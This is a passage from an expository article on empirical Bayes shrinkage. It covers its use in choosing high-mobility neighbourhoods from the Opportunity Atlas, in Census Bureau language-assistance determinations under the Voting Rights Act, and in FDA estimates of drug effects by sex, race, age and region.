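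Bergman and colleagues used a preliminary version of the Atlas data to decide which tracts qualified. In each tract, they regressed children's adult income rank on their parents' income rank and used the predicted rank of a child whose parents were at the 25th percentile as the tract's raw estimate. They then predicted the raw estimates from tract characteristics, including the poverty rate and the test scores of low-income fourth-graders, and shrank each raw estimate toward its prediction.

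The program selected roughly the top 20 percent of tracts within Seattle and the top 40 percent in the rest of the county. The researchers and the housing authorities then adjusted the map by hand. They added low-ranked tracts surrounded by high-ranked ones, removed high-ranked tracts surrounded by low-ranked ones, and dropped a few tracts where many voucher holders already lived. They also considered whether gentrification had made the data out of date, since the children had been born between 1980 and 1985. They found little sign of this in the recent test scores of low-income pupils, so they left the forecasts unchanged.

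For a program like this, the order of the estimates matters more than their accuracy. If every estimate moved the same proportion of the way to one target, shrinkage would not change the order or the selection. The order can change when R varies between tracts, because a thinly sampled tract above a common target moves down further than a well-sampled one. That is sensible if its high raw estimate is probably luck, but not if thinly sampled tracts really are better.

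### When precision predicts the true value

Standard empirical Bayes assumes that the precision of an estimate is unrelated to the true value. In *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Econometrica, 2026), the Stanford economist Jiafeng Chen shows that this assumption fails in the Atlas. Chen's main example is the chance that a Black child whose parents were at the 25th income percentile reaches the top fifth of family incomes as an adult. Tracts with many low-income Black families provide more data, so their estimates have smaller standard errors. These tracts also tend to be poorer, and their children are less likely to reach the top fifth. Tracts with noisier estimates therefore tend to have higher true mobility.

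Suppose, for example, that tracts with many families have an average true value of 30, tracts with few families average 40, and the two types are equally common, so the common target is 35. A few-family tract with a raw estimate of 40 and an R of 0.3 gets a final estimate of 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 35 = 36.5. A many-family tract with a raw estimate of 30 and an R of 0.9 gets 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 35 = 30.5. Each raw estimate already equals the average for its type, so neither should have moved. But the few-family estimate is off by 3.5 points and the many-family estimate by 0.5, because the common target gets more weight when a tract has less data.

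Shrinking estimates toward a common target can reverse a ranking. For example, a few-family tract with a raw estimate of 42 and a many-family tract with one of 38 might get 37.1 and 37.7, so the many-family tract ranks higher. If each type had its own target, the first estimate would lie between 40 and 42 and the second between 30 and 38, whatever the weights. The few-family tract would then rank higher, as both its own data and the record of similar tracts suggest it should.

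The problem would not show up in the mean squared error. If the true values of all the tracts have a variance of 40, an R of 0.3 implies a sampling variance of about 93. For a tract with few families and a true value of 40, shrinkage toward 35 cuts the mean squared error from 93 to about 21. The estimate is much more accurate, but it is too low on average, and so are the estimates for most other tracts of its type.

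Chen compares one tract in Englewood, New Jersey, with one in East Richmond, California. East Richmond's raw estimate is about five percentage points higher, and tracts with standard errors like East Richmond's also average about five points more than tracts with standard errors like Englewood's. Both gaps are large, since the true values have a standard deviation of only about 3.7 points. The standard method still ranks Englewood higher, because it shrinks Englewood's more precise estimate less. Chen chose these tracts because the methods disagree about them, so they illustrate the error but don't show how common it is.

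### Chen's remedy

Tracts with different standard errors are not exchangeable if the standard error helps to predict the true value. Chen's method, called CLOSE, therefore lets both the target and the spread of the true values depend on the standard error. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the average raw estimate at each level of standard error, using a smooth curve through all the tracts. Sampling errors average out, so this curve also estimates the average true value, and it supplies the target m for each tract. Then estimate the variance of the raw estimates around the curve at each level and subtract the sampling variance. The remainder is A, the variance of the true values at that level.
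2. Subtract m from each raw estimate and divide the result by the square root of A. Divide the standard error by the same number. The true values now have mean 0 and variance 1 at every level of standard error, so the usual assumption is reasonable again. Use all the tracts together to estimate the shape of their distribution, without requiring a bell curve.
3. Shrink each rescaled estimate using that distribution, then multiply by the square root of A and add m back.

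If the distribution is a bell curve, this is the usual shrinkage formula, except that m and A depend on the tract's standard error. In the constructed example, the targets would be about 40 and 30 instead of 35 for both.

### How much accuracy it recovers

Chen tested the method on 15 measures from the Atlas, all for children with parents at the 25th income percentile. The measures cover three outcomes (average income rank, the chance of reaching the top fifth, and incarceration) for each of five groups: everyone, white people, white men, Black people and Black men.

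The first test used simulated data, so the true values were known. Chen scored each method by how much of the possible reduction in mean squared error it achieved. Raw estimates scored 0 percent, and the best possible estimates, which use the true distribution, scored 100 percent. When the methods could also use tract characteristics, as in Seattle, the median score was 72 percent for the standard method and 95 percent for CLOSE.

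For average income rank, the two methods performed similarly. The standard method achieved 88 percent of the possible gain for white people and 85 percent for Black people, while CLOSE achieved 95 and 93 percent. The methods differed much more on the other outcomes, especially for Black people. For the chance of reaching the top fifth, the standard method achieved 76 percent for white people but only 56 percent for Black people, while CLOSE achieved 94 and 97 percent. For incarceration, the standard method achieved 82 and 52 percent, while CLOSE achieved 97 percent for both groups.

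Without tract characteristics, the standard method's median fell to 31 percent and CLOSE's to 86 percent. The standard method was less accurate than the raw estimates for four measures. It did worst on the chance of reaching the top fifth for everyone, where it increased the error by 1.6 times the possible reduction. This is partly because Chen followed the Seattle researchers in giving precise estimates more weight when calculating the target. This weighting is efficient if precision is unrelated to the true value, but otherwise it moves the target toward the well-sampled tracts. In the constructed example, it would lower the target from 35 to about 30.5, and the tract with few families and a raw estimate of 40 would get about 33 instead of 36.5.

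### Which tracts each method selects

The second test imitated the Seattle program on a larger scale. Chen selected the top third of tracts in each of the country's 20 largest commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work. A fair test needs new data on the selected tracts, but the Atlas publishes only one estimate for each. Chen therefore made two versions of each estimate. The first, used to choose tracts, added random noise, and the second, used to judge them, subtracted a rescaled copy of the same noise. If sampling errors are normally distributed and their size is known, the errors in the two versions are independent, and the procedure mimics choosing tracts with 90 percent of the children and checking the choice with the other 10 percent.

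The table shows the average outcome in the selected tracts when the two shrinkage methods also use tract characteristics. Higher numbers are better even for incarceration, because the aim there is to find high-incarceration areas that families could be encouraged to leave.

| Outcome | Group | Raw estimates | Standard method | CLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income rank | Everyone | 47.31 | 47.45 | 47.45 |
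| Average income rank | White | 50.91 | 51.61 | 51.64 |
| Average income rank | Black | 38.07 | 38.23 | 38.65 |
| Reaching the top fifth (%) | Everyone | 18.39 | 18.60 | 18.67 |
| Reaching the top fifth (%) | White | 21.93 | 23.19 | 23.51 |
| Reaching the top fifth (%) | Black | 7.80 | 6.77 | 10.20 |
| Incarceration (%) | Everyone | 3.69 | 4.00 | 4.39 |
| Incarceration (%) | White | 2.30 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
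| Incarceration (%) | Black | 5.78 | 5.79 | 8.21 |

The standard method selected worse tracts than the raw estimates for four of the 15 measures. It was worse by about a percentage point for the chances of Black people and Black men reaching the top fifth, and slightly worse for incarceration among white people and white men. When the method was used without tract characteristics, it did worse than the raw estimates for 14 of the 15 measures.

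The characteristics included the number of low-income Black children in each tract, but the standard method used this number only in a linear prediction of the average. That was evidently not enough for the outcomes where the precision of the estimates is most closely related to the true values.

For average income rank, CLOSE improved on the standard method by 0.43 percentile ranks for Black people and 0.63 for Black men. Chen values one rank at about $1,000 a year at the incomes of the Seattle families, so these gains are worth roughly $400 to $600 a year. The change for white people was negligible, and CLOSE was very slightly worse for white men.

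The Seattle program ranked tracts by the average income rank of children of all races. The two methods performed equally well on this measure, so the program's selection was probably sound by that standard. But about half of the families in the trial were Black, and a program could instead advise them using outcomes for Black children. In an earlier draft, Chen (2024) tested whether the extra noise in those estimates would cancel the benefit. With CLOSE, it did not. Estimates for Black children identified better tracts for Black children than white or combined estimates did, on all three outcomes. Chen acknowledges in the draft that advice tailored by race may face legal and ethical barriers. The case for such advice also depends on the shrinkage method, because the standard one performs worse than no shrinkage on some of the measures for Black children.

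### What the remedy still assumes

CLOSE assumes that the distribution of true values has the same shape at every level of standard error, though its center and width can change. The assumption seems fairly harmless. In Chen's simulated data, the shape varied across 20 bands of standard error, and the method still scored above 90 percent on every measure when it used tract characteristics.

A more troubling assumption is that the raw estimates are unbiased and normally distributed, with known standard errors. For a percentage based on few children, the standard error depends on the estimate itself. Two tracts might each have 20 children with a true 10 percent chance of reaching the top fifth. If four children in the first tract reach it, the raw estimate is 20 percent with a standard error of 8.9 points. If one child does in the second, the estimate is 5 percent with a standard error of 4.9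 points. The tracts differ only by luck, but CLOSE could treat the larger standard error as a sign of higher mobility and give the first tract a higher target.

Chen notes this mechanical link between an estimate and its standard error for simple percentages. The Atlas figures come from regressions, but a similar link probably affects them. The selection test would not detect it, because both versions of each estimate start from the same published number and share its random error. Some of the large gains for rare outcomes, such as Black children reaching the top fifth, could therefore be artificial. The gains for average income rank are smaller but more trustworthy, since an average rank is less closely tied to its standard error. Chen's 2024 draft leaves the effect of non-normal errors to future work.

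The method also needs enough estimates to show how the target and spread change with the standard error. The Atlas has thousands of tracts, but a study with 40 demographic groups could at best fit a simple line. A rough adjustment may still be worthwhile, since a version that used simple formulas for both relationships had a median score of 89 percent in Chen's simulations. With only a handful of groups, an analyst could hardly distinguish a real relationship from chance.

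Finally, CLOSE treats tracts as independent, although neighboring tracts often resemble each other. *Assumption-Lean Shrinkage and Model Averaging for Spatial Parameters* (2026) reports that borrowing information from nearby tracts substantially lowers the estimated error in the Atlas compared with empirical Bayes methods that ignore location. Nearby tracts could be a better shrinkage target for a thinly sampled tract than tracts across the region with similar standard errors. But shrinking toward neighbors could also hide a tract that differs sharply from its surroundings, as could the Seattle team's hand-drawn adjustments to fill holes in the map.

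## Language assistance at US elections

The Census Bureau uses shrinkage to estimate how many citizens have limited English, and these estimates have legal force. Under Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act, a county must provide ballots and other voting materials in a language group's language if the estimate for that group is above a fixed threshold. The requirement doesn't apply if the estimate is even slightly below the threshold.

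### The rule

Congress introduced the language provisions in 1975. According to the Census Bureau's *Section 203 Language Determinations*, the 2006 renewal extended them through 2032. It also required the Bureau to decide every five years where they apply, using mainly the American Community Survey, a continuous survey of households. The Bureau makes a separate decision for each language group in each jurisdiction. A jurisdiction is a county in most states and a town or similar unit in eight. In 2021 there were 73 language groups: 21 Asian, 51 American Indian or Alaska Native, and one Hispanic.

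A jurisdiction must provide materials in a group's language if the group passes two tests there:

- **Size:** the group's voting-age citizens with limited English number more than 10,000, or make up more than 5 percent of all voting-age citizens in the jurisdiction.
- **Literacy:** the illiteracy rate among those limited-English citizens is above the rate for all voting-age citizens nationally, which was 1.31 percent in the 2021 round.

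"Limited English" means speaking another language at home and speaking English less than "very well". "Illiteracy" means having less than a fifth-grade education. A whole state can qualify only under the 5 percent rule. For American Indian and Alaska Native groups, the Bureau also compares the number of limited-English citizens with the number of Native voting-age citizens of a reservation or similar area. If a group qualifies there, every jurisdiction containing any part of the area must comply.

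The Census Bureau (2021) listed 331 jurisdictions and three states in 2021, compared with 263 jurisdictions in 2016 and 248 in 2011. The UCLA Voting Rights Project's *Section 203 Impact on Turnout Data Report* (2025) concludes that language assistance raises turnout among Latino and Asian American voters, so a group that narrowly misses the threshold may vote less as a result. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Effective date; list of covered jurisdictions*, a determination takes effect on publication and no court can review it.

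### Very small samples

The 2021 round used survey responses from 2015 to 2019. It covered 73 groups in 7,859 jurisdictions, for a total of 573,707 combinations. The survey reached no adults from the group in about 495,100 of these combinations, and between one and five adults in about 48,000 more.

Many of the larger samples are also too small to give reliable estimates. The Bureau considers an estimate unreliable if its standard error exceeds 61 percent of the estimate. Among combinations with at least two limited-English citizens in the sample and an estimated 25 in the population, the median ratio of standard error to estimate was 47 percent, and a quarter of the combinations had ratios above 65 percent.

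The Bureau has therefore used shrinkage models in every round since 2011. *Statistical Modeling Methodology for the Voting Rights Act Section 203* (2012) describes the first of these models. Statisticians call this kind of work small area estimation.

### The 2021 model

The 2021 model, as described by Slud, Franco and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methodology (2021) for Voting Rights Act, Section 203 Determinations*, divides a group's adults in each place into nested categories. Some of the adults are citizens, some of those citizens have limited English, and some of those have less than a fifth-grade education. The model estimates three rates, each as a share of the category before it. For each rate p,

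log(p/(1 − p)) = prediction from covariates + place effect.

The covariates are known characteristics of the place. The place effect, or random effect, is the place's deviation from the prediction based on its covariates. These effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero, whose variance is A in the shrinkage formula. Because the mean is zero, the formula shrinks each place's estimate toward its prediction.

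The Bureau then multiplies the survey's raw estimate of the group's adult population by the modeled citizenship rate and the modeled limited-English rate. It divides the result by the raw estimate of all voting-age citizens in the jurisdiction and compares that share with 5 percent. Shrinkage therefore affects the estimated rates within a group, but not the estimate of the group's size.

For the largest Asian groups, the prediction of the limited-English rate uses the group's rate in the rest of the state, the share of the jurisdiction's adults with no college education, and the share born abroad. The last two cover everyone in the jurisdiction because the group's own figures were too noisy to help. For the Asian groups, predictions made from covariates alone correlated only weakly with the raw limited-English rates (0.06 to 0.22), though noise in the raw rates must account for some of that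 weakness.

The Bureau simplified the model for groups with less data:

- For the 21 groups sampled in more than 700 jurisdictions, it fitted a fully Bayesian model in which a place's three effects could be correlated. It divided the Hispanic group, by far the largest, into four regions with a model for each.
- For smaller groups it used empirical Bayes and assumed that the three effects were independent.
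- For groups with still less data it dropped some or all of the covariates. Without any, every place shrinks toward a single rate for the group.
- For some American Indian and Alaska Native groups, where a rate was close to 0 or 100 percent nearly everywhere, it dropped the place effects too and fitted one pooled rate.

The last of these is complete pooling. If it applies to the illiteracy rate, a group passes the literacy test everywhere or nowhere, regardless of the local data. The estimate of the pooled rate also uses a weak prior centered on one half, which matters in a tiny sample. If the survey found 20 limited-English citizens in the entire group, none of them illiterate, the usual Bayesian estimate would be 0.5/21, or 2.4 percent, and the group would pass.

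Each language group has its own model, so the borrowing is almost entirely between places. The estimate for Chinese citizens in one town depends on Chinese citizens in other towns, whereas in the German reading data a small group's estimate depended on the scores of pupils from other groups. The model can therefore make an unusual Chinese community look like a typical one. Suppose most members of a town's Chinese community immigrated late in life and speak little English. If the town's covariates are ordinary and its sample is small, much of the difference between this community and a typical one will disappear from the estimate.

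### Two towns near the 5 percent line

An invented example shows how this can decide a case. Two towns each have 1,000 voting-age citizens, including 200 from the same language group. The survey reached 20 of the 200 in each town. A town exceeds 5 percent if more than 50 of the 200, or 25 percent of the group, have limited English.

With 20 people in the sample, the raw rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This example assumes that true rates also typically lie about 10 points from their predictions, so R is 0.5, and that both towns pass the literacy test. The Bureau's model works with log odds, so its results would differ a little.

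| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Limited English in the sample | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Raw rate within the group | 30% | 20% |
| Raw share of all citizens | 6% | 4% |
| Rate predicted from covariates | 15% | 35% |
| Shrunken rate within the group | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Shrunken share of all citizens | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Must provide materials, by raw share | Yes | No |
| Must provide materials, by shrunken share | No | Yes |

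Shrinkage changes the share by 1.5 percentage points in each town. A researcher describing the towns might hardly notice the change, but it reverses the legal outcome in both. Town A does not have to print the ballots, even though its sample had more limited-English citizens than Town B's.

Shrinkage can make an estimate more accurate and the decision worse. Suppose town A's true rate is 30 percent, so it should qualify. Its shrunken rate will exceed 25 percent only if the raw rate exceeds 35 percent, which requires at least 8 limited-English citizens among the 20. The chance of that is 23 percent. If the raw rate were used instead, 6 would be enough, and town A's chance of qualifying would be 58 percent. Yet shrinkage reduces the mean squared error from 105 to about 83 squared percentage points, because town A is within the break-even distance for shrinkage. If town B's true rate is 20 percent,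 shrinkage raises its chance of wrongly qualifying from 20 to 59 percent.

These example towns are deliberately unusual. If the model's assumptions hold, comparing shrunken rates with the line produces fewer wrong decisions over all towns than comparing raw rates does. But that comparison treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Town A's estimate is 22.5 percent, with about a 36 percent chance that the true rate is above 25 percent. Someone who considered a missing ballot twice as bad as an unneeded one would require town A to provide the materials. The Bureau's determinations depend only on which side of the line the estimate falls, regardless of how uncertain it is.

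### The literacy test

Shrinkage often has a more favorable effect on the literacy test. Ignoring survey weights, the raw illiteracy rate in a sample of 76 or fewer limited-English citizens is either zero or above 1.31 percent, so the result depends on whether the sample happened to include anyone with less than a fifth-grade education.

The totals that Slud and colleagues give for Chinese citizens imply that about 11 percent of those with limited English are illiterate by this definition. At that rate, more than half of samples of five would include no illiterate person, and a town with such a sample would fail if judged on its raw rate. Shrinkage raises that rate from zero toward a prediction that will usually be well above the 1.31 percent threshold. For a group with a low national illiteracy rate, shrinkage can instead pull a town with one illiterate person in its sample below the threshold.

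### How far the errors fell

The table shows how many estimates for combinations of jurisdiction and language group had a standard error below 60 percent of the estimate, which is roughly the Bureau's limit for a usable estimate.

| Group's adults in the sample | Number with limited English: raw | Shrunken | Illiteracy rate: raw | Shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–10 | 2.4% | 24.3% | 3.4% | 34.4% |
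| 21–50 | 30.4% | 70.0% | 7.3% | 38.4% |
| 101–250 | 80.9% | 88.5% | 23.1% | 66.9% |
| More than 1,000 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 93.7% | 97.3% |

The gains were even larger in American Indian areas. In those with 21 to 50 adults in the sample, the share of estimates of the number of adults with limited English that were usable rose from 6.2 to 70.5 percent.

Slud and colleagues also compared relative errors (the standard error divided by the estimate) before and after shrinkage, for samples of at least five. They sorted the estimates into ten bands by how noisy the raw figure was. For the number of people with limited English, the median reduction in relative error ranged from about 16 percent in the most precise band to 44 percent in the noisiest. For the illiteracy rate, it ranged from 9 to 61 percent. But in every band for limited English, at least one estimate in 20 had a larger relative error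 after shrinkage.

Results for the previous round were similar. Slud, Ashmead and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Methodology (2016) for Voting Rights Act, Section 203 Determinations*, found that shrinkage typically cut the error variance of the limited-English share by at least 25 percent, and by much more when the share was near the 5 percent threshold. It increased the variance somewhat in a small proportion of cases, mostly those with large samples and small shares.

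These comparisons are less conclusive than Chen's tests on simulated neighborhoods, where the true values were known. The reported errors of the shrunken estimates are calculated from the model, which treats each place's deviation from the model's prediction as a random draw. They describe the typical error among places with similar model inputs, so an unusual community's estimate can be far off and still have a small reported error. A relative error can also fall just because the estimate has risen.

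### Too high in the smallest samples

A more independent check compares the sum of the estimates for many jurisdictions with the survey's raw total, in which most sampling error averages out. For Chinese citizens with limited English, the modeled total was within 1 percent of the raw total in jurisdictions where the survey reached more than 25 Chinese adults. It was 6 to 7 percent too low where the survey reached between 5 and 25, and 9 percent too high where it reached four or fewer. For two smaller Asian groups, the modeled totals were 47 and 54 percent too high where the survey reached four or fewer adults in the group.

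This resembles the problem that Chen found in the Opportunity Atlas, where the precision of an estimate helped predict the true value. Places where the survey reached very few members of a group apparently have lower limited-English rates than the covariates predict, so the model pulls their estimates up too far. In 2016 the Bureau left out the smallest samples when it fitted the models for larger groups. In tests for the 2021 round, doing so made the problem worse. If the Bureau had used only jurisdictions with at least five adults in the sample, the two totals would have been 67 and 91 percent too high. It therefore fitted the 2021 models to every jurisdiction with any data.

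The remaining bias favors coverage, but it probably changed few determinations, because a group with so few people in the sample is seldom a large part of the population. Only five combinations of a jurisdiction and a group had both a sample of five or fewer and a limited-English share above 5 percent.

### Which determinations changed

According to Slud and colleagues, most determinations would have been the same with raw estimates, but shrinkage added some places and removed others. Their comparison doesn't include the number or names of these places.

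For 226 combinations, the 90 percent confidence interval around the raw share included 5 percent. Most of these were in jurisdictions with fewer than 650 voting-age citizens. In 140 of the 226, the group passed the literacy test and had fewer than 10,000 limited-English citizens, so the 5 percent threshold decided the outcome. The Bureau required assistance in 59 of the 140. Shrinkage could have reversed only some of these decisions, though it may also have changed results on the literacy test elsewhere.

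The Native American Rights Fund's *2021 voter language assistance jurisdictions* notes that Iowa no longer had any covered jurisdiction in 2021, while Minnesota and Ohio gained coverage. These changes don't isolate the effect of shrinkage, because both the 2021 round of coverage decisions and the previous one used it. Between the two rounds, the population also changed, the Census Bureau adopted a different model, and the number of language groups rose from 68 to 73.

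The Census Bureau later found an error in the 2021 calculations. For two groups, the Houma and Alaska Native people of unspecified tribe, the program had left some values blank where it should have filled in predictions. The Bureau concluded that none of the missing values would have changed a determination.

### The 2026 round

The Census Bureau issued its last two rounds of determinations in early December of 2016 and 2021, so the next is due around early December 2026. As of December 5, 2026, the Bureau had not issued it.

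The Census Bureau has not announced which method it will use. Its *Annual Report of the Center for Statistical Research and Methodology* for fiscal year 2025 describes two candidates. The first is a Bayesian model that uses Pólya-gamma variables, which make models for rates easier to compute. The second is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. *A Machine Learning Approach for Counting Language Minority Groups* (2025) presents the second method. Staff had also prepared a production version of the Section 203 model for testing on the five-year survey data ending in 2023. A random forest usually has no explicit reliability weight, so if the Bureau chose that method, a town would find it harder to learn how much its own data had affected its estimate.

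According to the same annual report, a study of biases in the survey's variance estimates for very small groups has stopped because a staff member retired. Section 203 was one of its main applications, and any such biases would affect how far the margins of error near the 5 percent threshold can be trusted.

A delay in the 2021–2025 survey estimates is unlikely to be holding up the determinations. The Census Bureau (2026) said on December 4 that it was working toward releasing those estimates in January 2027. But the 2016 round used data from 2010 to 2014, and the 2021 round used data from 2015 to 2019. On that pattern, the 2026 round would use data from 2020 to 2024, which the Census Bureau's *This Week* (2026) scheduled for release on January 29, 2026. Those data are less complete for 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the survey and left an unprecedented amount of information missing.

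## Drug effects by sex, race and age in clinical trials

Doctors and patients want to know whether a drug works as well for women, for Black patients or for people over 65 as it does on average, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes gives them shrunken estimates. A clinical trial may have only two sexes, three racial groups or four regions from which to estimate how much groups differ, whereas the Census Bureau can use hundreds of jurisdictions.

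### Why the most extreme subgroups exaggerate

Trial planners usually recruit just enough patients to detect a drug's effect in all patients combined. If a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting that effect at the usual significance level, the true effect is about 3.2 times the standard error of its estimate. In a subgroup with a tenth of the patients, the standard error is about 3.2 times larger (the square root of 10), which makes it about as large as the effect. Even if the drug works equally well for everyone, this subgroup has about a 15 percent chance of appearing to do worse on the drug than without it.

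Readers tend to look at the most extreme results, which makes the problem worse. In a trial divided into ten such subgroups, the drug has about an 81 percent chance of appearing harmful in at least one. On average, the best subgroup will show 2.5 times the true benefit, and the worst will show a harm half as large as the true benefit.

Ohlssen's *Bayesian approaches to subgroup analysis and selection problems* describes two trials of the cancer drugs fluorouracil and levamisole, an example taken from Fleming. A hazard ratio here is the death rate on treatment divided by the death rate in the comparison group, so a value below 1 favors the treatment. In a trial of 162 patients, the hazard ratio was 0.57 for women and 0.91 for men, but in a trial of 619 patients, it was 0.85 for women and 0.50 for men. The difference between younger and older patients also reversed, although the overall hazard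 ratios, 0.72 and 0.67, were similar.

### Rinvoq's effects by sex, race and age

The hierarchical model works the same way for subgroups as for group averages, except that y and θ are now treatment effects, the differences in outcome between patients on the drug and patients on the comparison treatment. The parameter A measures how much the true effects differ between subgroups. Because patients are compared within each subgroup, a group can be much sicker than the others and still have an ordinary treatment effect.

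FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots* are web pages that show the public who took part in a new drug's trials and whether the results differed by sex, race or age. In the talk *Use of Bayesian Hierarchical Models in the Presentation of Subgroup Analyses*, FDA statistician Rothmann (2021) said that readers want to know what effect "someone like me" can expect.

The Snapshot for Rinvoq, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, covers a trial that compared it with methotrexate, an older treatment. The outcome was the share of patients whose symptoms improved by at least 20 percent. The raw effects in the table are the percentage-point differences in this share between the two treatments, calculated from the patient counts. The last column gives the same calculation for three other trials, which compared Rinvoq with a placebo and together had about 2,000 patients.

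| Group | Patients | Raw effect | FDA's shrunken effect (95% interval) | Raw effect in placebo trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 80 | 17 | 21 (2 to 40) | 31 |
| Women | 353 | 29 | 28 (18 to 38) | 34 |
| White | 349 | 25 | 26 (16 to 35) | 33 |
| Black | 26 | −12 | 6 (−32 to 43) | 30 |
| Asian | 48 | 58 | 51 (27 to 75) | 38 |
| Under 40 | 51 | 30 | 27 (10 to 45) | 19 |
| 40 to 64 | 295 | 29 | 28 (18 to 38) | 36 |
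| 65 or older | 87 | 15 | 21 (4 to 38) | 34 |

Among Black patients in the methotrexate trial, 5 of 15 responded to Rinvoq and 5 of 11 to methotrexate. The raw effect of −12 points has a standard error of about 19, so it is weak evidence. Shrinkage moved it about halfway to the overall effect of 26 points. In the placebo trials, which had 132 Black patients, the raw effect was 30 points, so the negative result in the smaller trial was probably due to chance. The age pattern also reversed, with patients under 40 having the largest raw effect of the three age groups in the methotrexate trial and the smallest in the placebo trials.

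For six of the eight groups, the shrunken estimate was closer to the placebo trials' result than the raw estimate was. For the other two, the raw and shrunken estimates were within a point of each other. This is only a rough test, because the trials differed in their comparison treatments and in the other drugs that patients took.

For race, the estimates were shrunk too little. The overall effect of 26 points would have been a better guess than the shrunken estimate for both Black and Asian patients. Their raw results were extreme in opposite directions, which made the racial groups look very different, increased the estimate of A and weakened the shrinkage. The consumer Snapshot states that Rinvoq worked similarly in all three racial groups, which the placebo trials support but an interval from −32 to 43 does not.

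Bornkamp, Best and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian shrinkage methods for routine estimation of subgroup treatment effects*, tested shrinkage on three sets of near-identical late-stage trials. They used the subgroup results of one trial to predict those of its counterparts. In preliminary results, hierarchical models predicted better than both the raw subgroup estimates and the overall effect in all three sets. The overall effect predicted better than the raw estimates in one set and worse in the other two, so patients' responses probably differed somewhat between subgroups.

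### What FDA's draft guidance says about subgroups

In January 2026, FDA published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a nonbinding draft guidance for drug companies. FDA had not issued a final version as of December 5, 2026. The industry group PhRMA welcomed the draft but asked FDA to limit the burden of justifying and documenting Bayesian analyses, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*.

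In the draft, FDA accepts that subgroups can be exchangeable if there is no prior reason to expect the drug's effect to differ between them. Its counterexample is a cancer drug that targets a particular molecule. Patients whose tumors carry the molecule should benefit more, so the two possible orderings of the subgroups by benefit are not equally likely. In such cases FDA suggests including the known cause of the difference in the model and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. This is the same remedy as shrinking a group's average toward a value predicted from its characteristics.

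Sex, race and age often fail this test, for different reasons. If women clear a drug from the blood more slowly than men, the same pill gives them a higher effective dose. If patients in one racial group live farther from clinics and miss more doses, a drug may help them less even though their biology is the same. Age groups have a natural order, but an exchangeable model treats patients under 40 as no more similar to those aged 40 to 64 than to those over 65. The problem with age is clearer for side effects than for benefits because, as Rothmann points out, side effects can become more frequent with age.

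Modeling one characteristic at a time can also lead researchers to attribute a difference to the wrong characteristic. Rothmann cites an analysis in which aspirin had a larger effect on stroke in women, but the women were older than the men. Shrinking the estimated sex difference would not have shown whether age caused it.

Rothmann correctly argues that a model accounts for part of the noise even when its exchangeability assumption is wrong. But a subgroup with a known reason to respond differently is more likely to lie past the break-even distance, beyond which shrinkage increases its error.

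### Four regions, and many possible amounts of shrinkage

Even when exchangeability is reasonable, the analyst needs to know A, which is hard to estimate from a few subgroups. For sex, the only evidence is a single difference between men and women, which in the Rinvoq trial was 12 points with a standard error of 12. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* notes that characteristics with two to five levels provide little information to update the prior assumption about A.

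A trial compared the diabetes drug liraglutide with a placebo in people at high risk of heart disease. The hazard ratio for a first major cardiac event was 0.87 overall, but it was 0.62 in Asia and 1.01 in North America, which might suggest that North Americans did not benefit. Rothmann reports the raw and shrunken results for four regions. The last four columns of the table show the results of applying the shrinkage formula to the same data with A held fixed. Each of these columns is headed by the square root of A, which is the typical deviation of a region's true log hazard ratio from the average. A deviation of 0.1 is roughly a 10 percent difference in the hazard ratio.

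| Region | Raw | FDA's shrunken estimate | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Europe | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| North America | 1.01 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Rest of the world | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Fit to the data, relative to 0.1 | | | 90% | 100% | 64% | 35% |

The bottom row shows the relative probability of the four raw results under each value. The results are almost as probable if the regions do not differ as they are with a typical deviation of 0.1, and a deviation of 0.2 is not much less plausible. Yet across those three columns, the estimate for Asia ranges from 0.87 to 0.75, and the estimate for North America ranges from a clear benefit to almost none. Because the data fit all three values about equally well, the choice between them depends largely on the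 prior.

Published advice on that prior varies widely. For a trial planned around an effect of 0.3 on this scale, *Unified implementation* suggests priors with median deviations ranging from 0.10 to 0.67. In its liraglutide analysis, FDA used a prior meant to be neutral. In its 2026 draft, the agency warns that such priors can strongly affect the estimates when data are sparse, and cites a 2006 article in which Gelman criticized the family of priors it had used for liraglutide.

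A global model gets more evidence by estimating the differences by sex, race, age, region and other characteristics together. A trial might then have 10 to 30 subgroup effects from which to estimate A. But this requires the stronger assumption that differences between the sexes and differences between regions come from the same distribution.

### Borrowing from adults to children

Children's trials are often too small to show on their own whether a drug works, so companies may propose using results from adults as the prior. Under the 2026 draft, they may do so if the disease and the response to the drug are similar enough in adults and children, but they are expected to discount the adult data. Otherwise the adult results alone could meet the standard for approval, regardless of the results in children.

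FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a case study on rare diseases, describes how the agency handled belimumab, a treatment for lupus. The children's trial enrolled only 93 patients. In that trial, 52.8 percent of patients on belimumab responded, compared with 43.6 percent on placebo. The odds ratio was 1.5, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.6 to 3.5, so the trial alone could not show that the drug worked. In two adult trials, with 1,125 patients on the same dose or on placebo, the odds ratios were 1.5 and 1.8.

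At FDA's request, the company used a robust mixture prior, which combines two distributions. One is the effect found in adults. The other is centered on no effect and so vague that it counts as only a few patients. The analyst gives the adult part a starting weight w, which expresses how likely it is that the adult results apply to children. The children's data then change the weight to

w × f₁ / (w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₀),

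where f₁ and f₀ are the probabilities that the adult part and the vague part gave to the result that occurred. If the children's result is very unlike the adults', f₁ is small and the analysis borrows little.

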